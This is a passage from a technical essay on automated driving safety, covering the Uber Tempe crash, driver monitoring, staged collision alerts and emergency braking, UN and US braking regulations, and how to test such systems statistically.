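| Braking by Uber's later software | More than 4 | Gentle braking avoids the collision |
| Volvo's collision warning alone | 2.5 | The car stops only if the operator brakes within 1.3 s |
| Volvo's AEB | 1.4 | Avoids the collision in 17 of 20 simulations |
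| Full braking, with 0.3 s for the brakes to respond | 1.2 | Impact at about 31 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's jerk limit | 1.2 | Impact at about 56 km/h |
| What happened | – | Impact at 63 km/h |

Removing the one-second delay, now the best-known flaw in the design, would have achieved little on its own. Uber limited jerk to 5 m/s³, which suited a fairly comfortable stop rather than an emergency one. At that limit, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left.

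Volvo's AEB did well in the simulations partly because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk out of its path. In the other three simulations, the impact speed fell below 16 km/h. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent track test, the same model also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. The impact speeds in the table may be too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the pedestrian were still in the way.

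Uber's software could not have given a distracted operator a collision warning early enough. At 4.3 seconds before impact, it classified the pedestrian as an unknown, stationary object outside the car's path, so it had no collision to warn about. A signal that the system's classifications might be untrustworthy might have done better. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the classification had changed at least twice, which a monitor could have treated as a sign of trouble. A driver alerted then who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped by braking at just under 5 m/s². But such a monitor would also produce many false alarms if classifications often change harmlessly in city traffic.

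Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. At that distance, braking at less than 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. Uber revised the software knowing what had happened, so this doesn't show how the software would handle the next unusual case.

An attentive operator probably could have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The car came out of a bend 74 metres before the point of impact, and from there the road was lit and the view was clear. By the stopping-distance formula, she could have waited 2.6 seconds from that point before braking fully, or 1.2 seconds before braking at 4 m/s², and still stopped in time. The agency names her failure to watch the road as the probable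 cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

### What drivers add

These cases are a biased sample that makes the driver look like the weakest part of the system, because investigators examine crashes but usually not timely takeovers. On the test track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle without help from the car. On real roads, drivers start most takeovers themselves. In some of the driver-initiated takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the car's data did not include a vehicle that was plainly visible.

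*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge's work, calls human variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies for human error would work. The flexibility that makes people inconsistent also lets them deal with situations no designer foresaw. For example, a driver can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle without first deciding whether she is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

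Drivers can also reject a mistaken intervention. If a car starts to brake for a shadow on a motorway, a driver who presses the accelerator may prevent a collision from behind. Overriding the system works best when the intervention is gradual. Bainbridge points out that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster and from more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and most drivers can't do even that within the first second of an emergency stop.

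The driver is therefore most useful as a backup when they have several seconds to spare and can see what is wrong. An early alert is also most likely to work under these conditions.

### Monitoring the driver

Many cars check whether the driver is paying attention by measuring whether they apply a little force to the steering wheel. This shows that a hand is there, but requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to crashes or steering times on the test track. The check can also make the system harder to use. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off the system.

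A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better, and it would very likely have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking away. Uber's cars already had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also put a second person back in each car. A private driver has no supervisor, so the car has to enforce attention itself, for example by turning off the assistance after repeated alerts.

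Victor and colleagues' reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed. Eye tracking doesn't detect this problem, because a driver who is watching an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake looks the same to a camera as one who is about to brake.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a system that uses eye movements, heart rate, sweating and data from the car to estimate whether a driver would respond to a takeover request, how fast and how well. In tests, its estimates were correct 96% of the time for whether the driver would respond, 93% for how fast and 83% for how well. If the driver seems inattentive, a controller alerts them or slows the car, which gives them more time.

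The design is unfinished, and its sensors include special glasses and a smartwatch, which few drivers would wear for this purpose. Calinescu and colleagues also consider the system accurate enough only because it is meant for cars that can stop safely without the driver. In a car that can't, the 4% of predictions that are wrong about whether the driver would respond at all could be fatal.

Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Driver-WM* that current monitoring systems recognise a driver's present state, such as distraction or tiredness, but don't predict how it will change with the traffic. Their model forecasts the driver's movements from video of the cabin and the road. The forecast could show that a driver is getting ready to brake, but not what the driver expects the car to do.

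Even imperfect driver monitoring helps the car decide when to act, because an alert's usefulness depends on how likely the driver is to respond. A car that detects a driver looking at a phone can alert earlier and rely less on the driver to respond. But it is risky for the car to delay braking just because the driver's eyes are on the road.

### Responsibility after an alert

An alert can also shift blame to the driver, because the manufacturer can argue that the driver knew about the problem and should have acted. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that name for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over what an automated system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the driver's expense.

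The phrase "human in the loop" can have the same effect. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* says the phrase promises that human judgment can always overrule the machine, when in practice control is spread over several people and systems. The system in Tempe relied on the operator to intervene but gave her 0.2 seconds' notice.

Streetsblog USA (2020) reported that Uber faced no charges and that the operator was awaiting trial for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This partly fits Elish's description, since the person nearest the crash bore the criminal blame for a failure the company had contributed to. But watching the road was her job, and company rules banned phones. She would probably have had time to brake if she had been looking, though she could not have prevented the crash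 by responding to the alert.

That distinction supports the usual reply to Elish, that a driver's responsibility should depend on whether they had a fair chance to respond. Drivers who ignore a clear alert for ten seconds can't reasonably blame the car for everything that follows. Without this principle, manufacturers would have little reason to give good alerts, and drivers would have little reason to heed them.

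A warning gives drivers a fair chance only if it leaves enough time for slow drivers as well as average ones. At the speed of the Tempe crash, about 72 km/h, a driver braking at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds of warning on top of the reaction time. On the curve for surprised drivers, the slowest 5% need more than 2.4 seconds to react, so an alert about a stationary obstacle would have to come about 4.9 seconds before impact to give the other 95% a fair chance. A driver who needs six seconds to take over would need the alert 8.5 seconds before impact.

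The driver must also be able to tell from the alert what to do, and must know beforehand that responding is their job. NHTSA is now examining both points in the Tesla case. A manufacturer that advertises a car as able to handle all conditions weakens its own claim that the driver should have known better.

The alert must also be credible. A manufacturer could protect itself legally by alerting drivers to everything, since every crash would then have an alert on record before it. But drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Courts and regulators should therefore ask how many false alarms the driver had received before the alert that preceded the crash.

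The hardest condition to meet is that the task must be humanly possible. It is reasonable to forbid drivers to watch television at the wheel, but less reasonable to expect them to stay fully alert for hours while the car does everything right, and then to treat one lapse as the sole cause of a crash. A manufacturer that relies on drivers' attention should share responsibility for maintaining it, by monitoring drivers and limiting when they can use the assistance.

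The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping covers a Level 3 system for speeds up to 60 km/h. As Calinescu and colleagues describe the rule, the car must check that the driver is available and ask for a takeover early enough for an attentive driver to resume control safely. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself.

Some failures develop within a few seconds and without earlier signs, which leaves the driver too little time to respond. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

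## Combining alert and braking, and testing the result

A combined system starts with the mildest step while there is still time and moves to a stronger one if the driver doesn't respond or the danger grows.

### Five stages from symbol to stop

The numbers in this design are starting values for a designer to test, not results.

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Driver's override | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
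| Status change | Monitor's score passes a low threshold | Silent yellow symbol naming the cause | None needed | Score stays below the threshold for 5 s |
| Alert | Crash probability passes the alert threshold | Chime and seat vibration | Braking, steering or switching the assistance off | Driver acts, or the problem clears |
| Gentle slowing | No response 2 s after the alert | Braking at up to 2 m/s² | Pressing the accelerator | Driver takes over, or the road is clear |
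| Hard braking | A sensor that still works detects an obstacle, and gentle braking can't avoid it | Braking at up to 8 m/s² or more | Pressing the accelerator hard, or steering firmly | Danger passes, or the car stops and holds |
| Controlled stop | No response about 10 s after a loud alert | Hazard lights, then a steady stop | Taking the wheel and using a pedal | Car stands still and calls for help |

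The five-second wait in the first row keeps the symbol from flickering when the score hovers around the threshold. The expected-cost rule sets the alert threshold, so the threshold is lower in a car that has no separate sensor to trigger braking later.

The car should treat the driver as having responded only once the driver moves the pedals or the steering wheel, so looking up alone shouldn't cancel the later stages. On the test track, 21 drivers looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it. If the car has found no obstacle and the only problem is that its camera may be unreliable, looking up is enough of a response, and the car can delay slowing down.

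When the camera may be unreliable, the system should also limit how much it slows the car. Slowing by 20 km/h and holding the lower speed is reasonable, but stopping on an empty motorway because of glare creates a new danger.

The stages don't always come in this order. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car should brake hard at once. If the driver falls asleep on an empty road, the car should alert the driver, then slow gently to a controlled stop without braking hard.

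The controlled stop is the riskiest stage to design, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a fatal crash. The hard shoulder is a much better place to stop, but reaching it means changing lanes, and a car that has lost its perception can't detect whether the next lane is free. Such a car should probably stay in its lane and slow down over a long distance with its hazard lights on.

### What gentle slowing gains

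Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) when it alerts the driver to a truck stopped in its lane 150 m ahead. The driver needs 6 seconds to take over. At constant speed the car reaches the truck in 5.4 seconds, so it hits the truck at full speed before the driver takes over.

If the car slows at 2 m/s² from the moment of the alert, it covers

27.8 × 6 − ½ × 2 × 6² = 131 m

in those 6 seconds. It is then doing 57 km/h with 19 m left, and the driver can still stop by braking at 6.5 m/s². If the driver never responds, automatic braking at 8 m/s² needs only 16 m from that speed.

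Slowing also does little harm if the alert turns out to be false. A car following one second behind, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, comes only about 2 m closer in that time. In this example, the car with the safety system starts slowing at once instead of waiting two seconds, which makes sense when it has detected an actual obstacle and a camera shows that the driver is looking away.

### When the backup uses the same failed perception

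In the van example, AEB that relied on the dazzled camera could not brake. A block diagram of such a car may show two safety functions, but both depend on the same component.

The backup therefore needs its own sensor, such as a radar, or at least its own logic. A simple program that brakes for anything growing fast in the image doesn't need the network to recognise a truck, but it still fails if the sun has washed out the image.

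Two sensors don't necessarily fail independently. Suppose a camera misses one vehicle in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss one vehicle in 100,000. But if heavy spray affects both, the radar might miss one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, and both then miss one in 10,000. A designer has to measure this overlap, because it can't be calculated from the separate miss rates.

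The designer must also decide what to do when the sensors disagree. If either one can trigger hard braking on its own, the car brakes when either makes a false detection. Radar, for example, can mistake a metal plate or a bridge for an obstacle. If both must agree, the car fails to brake whenever either one misses the obstacle.

The car can use the trustworthiness signal to decide whether hard braking requires both sensors. While the monitor rates the camera as reliable, the car can brake hard only if both the camera and the radar detect a hazard. When the monitor flags the camera, the radar's detection can be enough. Until the conditions for hard braking are met, a detection by either sensor is enough for an alert or gentle slowing, where a mistake does less harm. Relying on the monitor makes it a possible point of failure, because if it doesn't flag a blinded camera, the camera's missed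 detection can still prevent hard braking.

### A simulated test of driver and braking together

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared backups that use shared data with backups that use separate data. In a simulator, openpilot drove at 80 km/h towards slower traffic while its perception gave a wrong distance to the vehicle ahead, a wrong road curvature, or both. Without safeguards, the car collided or left its lane in every run.

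The simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible sign of trouble. AEB used either openpilot's wrong data or accurate data of its own. Some runs also had command limits, which block openpilot from accelerating or braking too hard. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Safeguards | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
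| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| AEB alone, shared data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB alone, separate data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limits and AEB, shared data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and AEB, separate data | 100% | 53% | 52% |

When the distance was wrong, AEB prevented every accident if it had its own data, but fewer than one in five if it used shared data. Having its own data made almost no difference when the curvature was wrong, because braking does little to help a car that is steering out of its lane.

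No test isolated the collision warning. It was one of several signs that could prompt the simulated driver, so the results don't show how much it contributed. When another vehicle braked suddenly to a stop, the car hit it in 10 of 20 runs with accurate perception but no driver or AEB, despite the warning.

The driver alone prevented more accidents with a reaction time of 1 second instead of 2.5, but still only 53% of those caused by a wrong distance and 78% of those caused by a wrong curvature.

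The perfect score for separate data comes partly from very early braking. Under the study's formula, a car at 80 km/h brakes at 90% of full force once the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds in the example of the van. A real AEB system with this setting would brake for many vehicles that were about to turn off. Chen and colleagues give no figure for unneeded braking, so their results show the value of separate data but don't establish whether the setting is a good one.

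### Who has priority

When both values were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver and AEB together prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues blame the drop on their AEB having priority over the driver, which let it override a driver who was dealing with the steering fault.

The study's figures suggest another cause. The runs with driver and AEB also had the command limits. With those limits but no AEB, the driver prevented only 38%, and adding AEB raised that figure. The limits, or the way they interacted with the driver's commands, seem to have caused most of the harm. The study doesn't explain why, but it shows that one safeguard can make another less effective, and that a designer has to test each combination.

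Conflicts between driver and machine are real all the same. The driver may press the accelerator while AEB brakes, or steer left while the assistance steers right. Uber avoided a conflict of this kind by switching off Volvo's AEB, which removed a system that would probably have prevented the death in Tempe. A fixed order of priority is a better solution, and four rules cover most cases:

- If driver and car both brake, the brakes follow whichever demand is harder.
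- AEB overrides the driver assistance, including any command to accelerate.
- The driver's steering and pedals override the assistance at all times.
- The driver can cancel AEB, but only with a deliberate action, such as pushing the accelerator to the floor.

The last rule is the most debatable. Drivers need to be able to cancel the automatic braking when the car brakes for a shadow and a lorry is close behind, but a startled driver whose foot slips onto the accelerator shouldn't cancel it by accident just before a crash. Requiring a firm press on the accelerator for a few tenths of a second is a compromise, and driver trials are needed to test whether people can manage it.

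Braking and steering also share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total and braking uses 8, they can still provide about 4 m/s² for steering. A car that detects a firm steering movement could ease the brakes slightly so the driver can get around the obstacle.

### The UN rules on warning and braking

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that the European Union, Japan and many other countries apply. The United States has its own standards.

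UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) is the first version of the regulation covering AEB in cars and vans. India has a standard modelled on it, published by the research association ARAI. ARAI (2026) gives the same order of events, in which the system detects a possible collision, warns the driver and then brakes.

If a car is closing on another too fast for AEB to avoid the collision, Regulation 152 requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the system couldn't have anticipated the collision that early, the warning may come as late as the start of braking. The same applies to pedestrians. The system must then demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², and the driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking.

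Since a surprised driver typically needs over a second to react, 0.8 seconds is too short for most drivers to act before the car does. A warning at the legal minimum mainly lets people brace themselves and understand why the car is braking. A manufacturer that wants the driver to prevent the hard stop must warn earlier than the regulation requires.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a record of the regulation's history, an amendment that took effect in September 2021 improved the checks for false reactions, such as unneeded braking, and added provisions for switching AEB off automatically. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle forum endorsed a new working group on AEB.

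Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and later amendments raised its maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over, and within 4 seconds it must make the prompt more insistent and add a vibration or similar signal. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the first prompt before it begins to stop itself, braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may begin stopping immediately if there is a severe failure.

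When a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or swerve by itself, as hard as necessary, without waiting for the driver to answer a request. Like the five-stage design, the regulation separates this fast response to an obstacle from the slower process for an unresponsive driver.

Regulation 171 covers supervised driver assistance, so it is the closest to the problem of the van. The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires every car with such a system to have AEB, and the assistance must not suppress AEB while it is active. These clauses keep AEB switched on but don't require it to have its own sensors, so a car can satisfy them and still have AEB that fails together with the assistance.

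The regulation also sets a timetable for when a driver looks away while travelling faster than 10 km/h. The table gives the latest permitted time for each step.

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest step | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately | 361 m |
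| 18 s | Start of a controlled stop | 500 m |

A manufacturer may skip steps or act sooner. The timetable is slower when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road, and a stronger one follows 10 seconds later.

This schedule is sensible for a lapse of attention on an open road, but it can't protect anyone from a truck 150 m ahead, because the driver would get the first request 11 m before the impact. The collision warning and AEB need different timing, and UNECE requires the attention warnings to take account of both systems.

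Regulation 171 also requires something like a trustworthiness signal. The system must aim to detect when it is outside the conditions it can handle, tell the driver immediately, and stop assisting in a controllable way. If it detects that conditions it can't handle lie ahead, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation doesn't specify this time in seconds; the manufacturer describes its strategy, and the approval authority assesses it.

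If the system can't detect one of its own limits, the manufacturer must document this and justify why it doesn't affect safety. This requirement could expose many silent failures before a car goes on sale, but only those the manufacturer knows about. The regulation's introduction also states that current monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

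A later amendment, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets manufacturers skip hands-on requests and allows the system to start manoeuvres itself. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed further changes and sent them to a vote in June. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) warns that these changes would allow risky technology, including overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation.

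GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records similar doubts within the working party. Norway's delegate welcomed better driver monitoring but thought the new freedoms might bring supervised systems too close to automated ones. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The task force's chair replied that the amendments add new uses and don't respond to safety problems, but this doesn't really address China's request for evidence.

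### The US standard

The US rule on collision warning and AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. NHTSA (2024) sets out four parts of the rule in its response to carmakers' objections.

First, the car must have equipment that warns the driver of an imminent collision with a sound and a visual signal, and that applies the brakes automatically. The warning and the braking must both work between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

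The second part consists of track tests in which the car must not touch the target. The tests with a vehicle ahead go up to 80 km/h if nobody brakes, and up to 100 km/h if a robot presses the pedal too softly. Some pedestrian tests are run in the dark, because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The standard doesn't prescribe when or how hard the car must brake, so a manufacturer can choose early, gentle braking or late, hard braking, as long as the car stops in time.

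The third part consists of two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to its deceleration, so a car that brakes gently for no reason can still pass.

The fourth part requires the car to show the driver a warning light if AEB detects a fault or can no longer meet the standard, including when a sensor is blocked. This makes a basic reliability signal compulsory, but the standard does much less to address a network that misses a truck in a clear image.

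The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, argued that requiring zero contact was impractical. In NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one car avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and that car didn't avoid contact in every run of the hardest test. The carmakers asked NHTSA to tolerate contact below 10 km/h, or to let a car pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs.

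NHTSA refused both requests. It pointed out that the successful car cost less than the market average and that its maker hadn't designed it for the standard. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h with a stationary target. The share of vehicles that avoided the target every time rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models. The agency concluded that carmakers could comply by September 2029.

### The proposed delay

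On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move that deadline to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite that title, the extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

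The main reason is that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to preliminary tests. NHTSA's administrator said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. Carmakers asked for such a procedure in 2024, but the agency turned them down.

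Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, arguing that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB, that the industry had over five years to comply, and that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars that also rely on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposes the delay.

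The 90% figure counts cars with "some form of AEB", which may include systems that work only at low speed. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could mean more than 700 additional deaths. The actual number is probably lower, because carmakers will keep improving their systems even without the deadline.

NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking, which may be the most useful part of the proposal. A car that must avoid all contact at higher speeds has to start braking earlier, when the threat is less certain, so a stricter test can lead to more unneeded braking. Without data on how often this happens and how dangerous it is, nobody can say whether a delay prevents more harm than it causes. The agency could also keep the 2029 deadline for most tests and postpone only those at high speed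 and in low light.

### Four kinds of test

A legal standard can cover only a few situations, so the designer of a staged system needs a broader test plan. The plan needs several kinds of test because each provides information that the others can't.

Track tests show whether the stages work in the right order. Besides the usual stationary and braking targets, they should include deliberate faults. An engineer can cover the camera, shine a strong lamp into it or delete the target from the perception software's output. The engineer then checks whether the alert comes and whether the separate sensor still triggers the brakes. A test driver should also try every override at every stage, including pairs such as steering while pressing the accelerator.

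Replay means running the software on recorded drives. It lets a designer count alerts and brakings over thousands of hours and compare two versions on the same traffic. People then have to review the recordings to decide which interventions were necessary. The designer can also use replay to check the monitor's calibration.

In replay, the recording doesn't change in response to the new software. If the software brakes where the old car didn't, the recording continues as though the car had kept its speed, and the vehicle behind doesn't respond. Replay can therefore show when the software would first intervene, but the designer needs a simulator or a test track to find out how the situation would have ended.

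Driver trials measure how people respond to the alerts. Participants should use the system for several weeks before the critical event, so they have time to trust it and to get tired of its false alarms. Each person can be truly surprised only once, which makes these trials expensive. Suppose 28% of drivers crash with the current design, as happened on the Swedish test track, and a new alert halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs about 130 drivers in each group.

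Fleet data come from customers' cars. Before a new version controls the brakes, it can run in the background and record when it would have braked. If the driver carried on at the same speed and nothing happened, braking would probably have been unnecessary. After release, the car should record each stage, the driver's response time and every override. Takeovers with no alert beforehand deserve close attention because some reveal silent failures.

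Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, but its term "safety-critical occurrence" covers only collisions that injure someone or set off an airbag or similar device. A designer who waited for those would learn about a bad threshold too late, after a serious crash had already happened.

### What zero events can show

The two US false-activation tests check whether a system brakes wrongly for one steel plate or one pair of parked cars. A system that brakes wrongly on half of its passes over such a plate would still have a 50% chance of passing a single run.

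More runs help, but rare events need a lot of driving. Suppose unneeded braking happens independently at an average rate of r times an hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then

e^(−rn)

If unneeded braking happens at random at an average rate of r times per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours of testing falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence, after n hours with no unneeded braking, that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. This is known as the *rule of three*.

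A hundred ten-second test runs without false braking add up to only 17 minutes of driving. By the rule of three, they exclude only false-braking rates above 11 an hour. That limit is useless for a system that should brake wrongly less than once a year, and it applies to ordinary roads only if the track resembles them.

The next table shows how much test cars must drive without a single event to support different claims. The last column assumes 100 cars that each drive 8 hours a day. The third claim is based on the earlier estimate that AEB prevents one crash in about 15 million km, or 300,000 hours at 50 km/h.

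| Claim | Hours without an event | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one unneeded hard braking per driver per year (400 hours) | 1,200 | 1.5 days |
| Less than one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Fewer unneeded hard brakings than crashes prevented | 900,000 | 3 years |

The third claim is stricter than necessary, because most unneeded braking harms nobody. But measuring how often unneeded braking causes a crash takes a similar amount of driving, which test cars can't provide. Ten thousand customers' cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would log 900,000 hours in under 12 weeks.

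If one event occurs, the test is still useful, but the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The designer must not dismiss the event as a fluke and restart the count. The hours also have to come from the conditions the claim covers, since a million hours in California provide little evidence about driving in snow.

A software update poses the hardest testing problem because, strictly speaking, the new version has no hours on the road. Engineers can replay old recordings through both versions to find where they behave differently, and concentrate on those moments. They can then release the update to a small share of cars first and withdraw it if unneeded braking reaches a limit set in advance.
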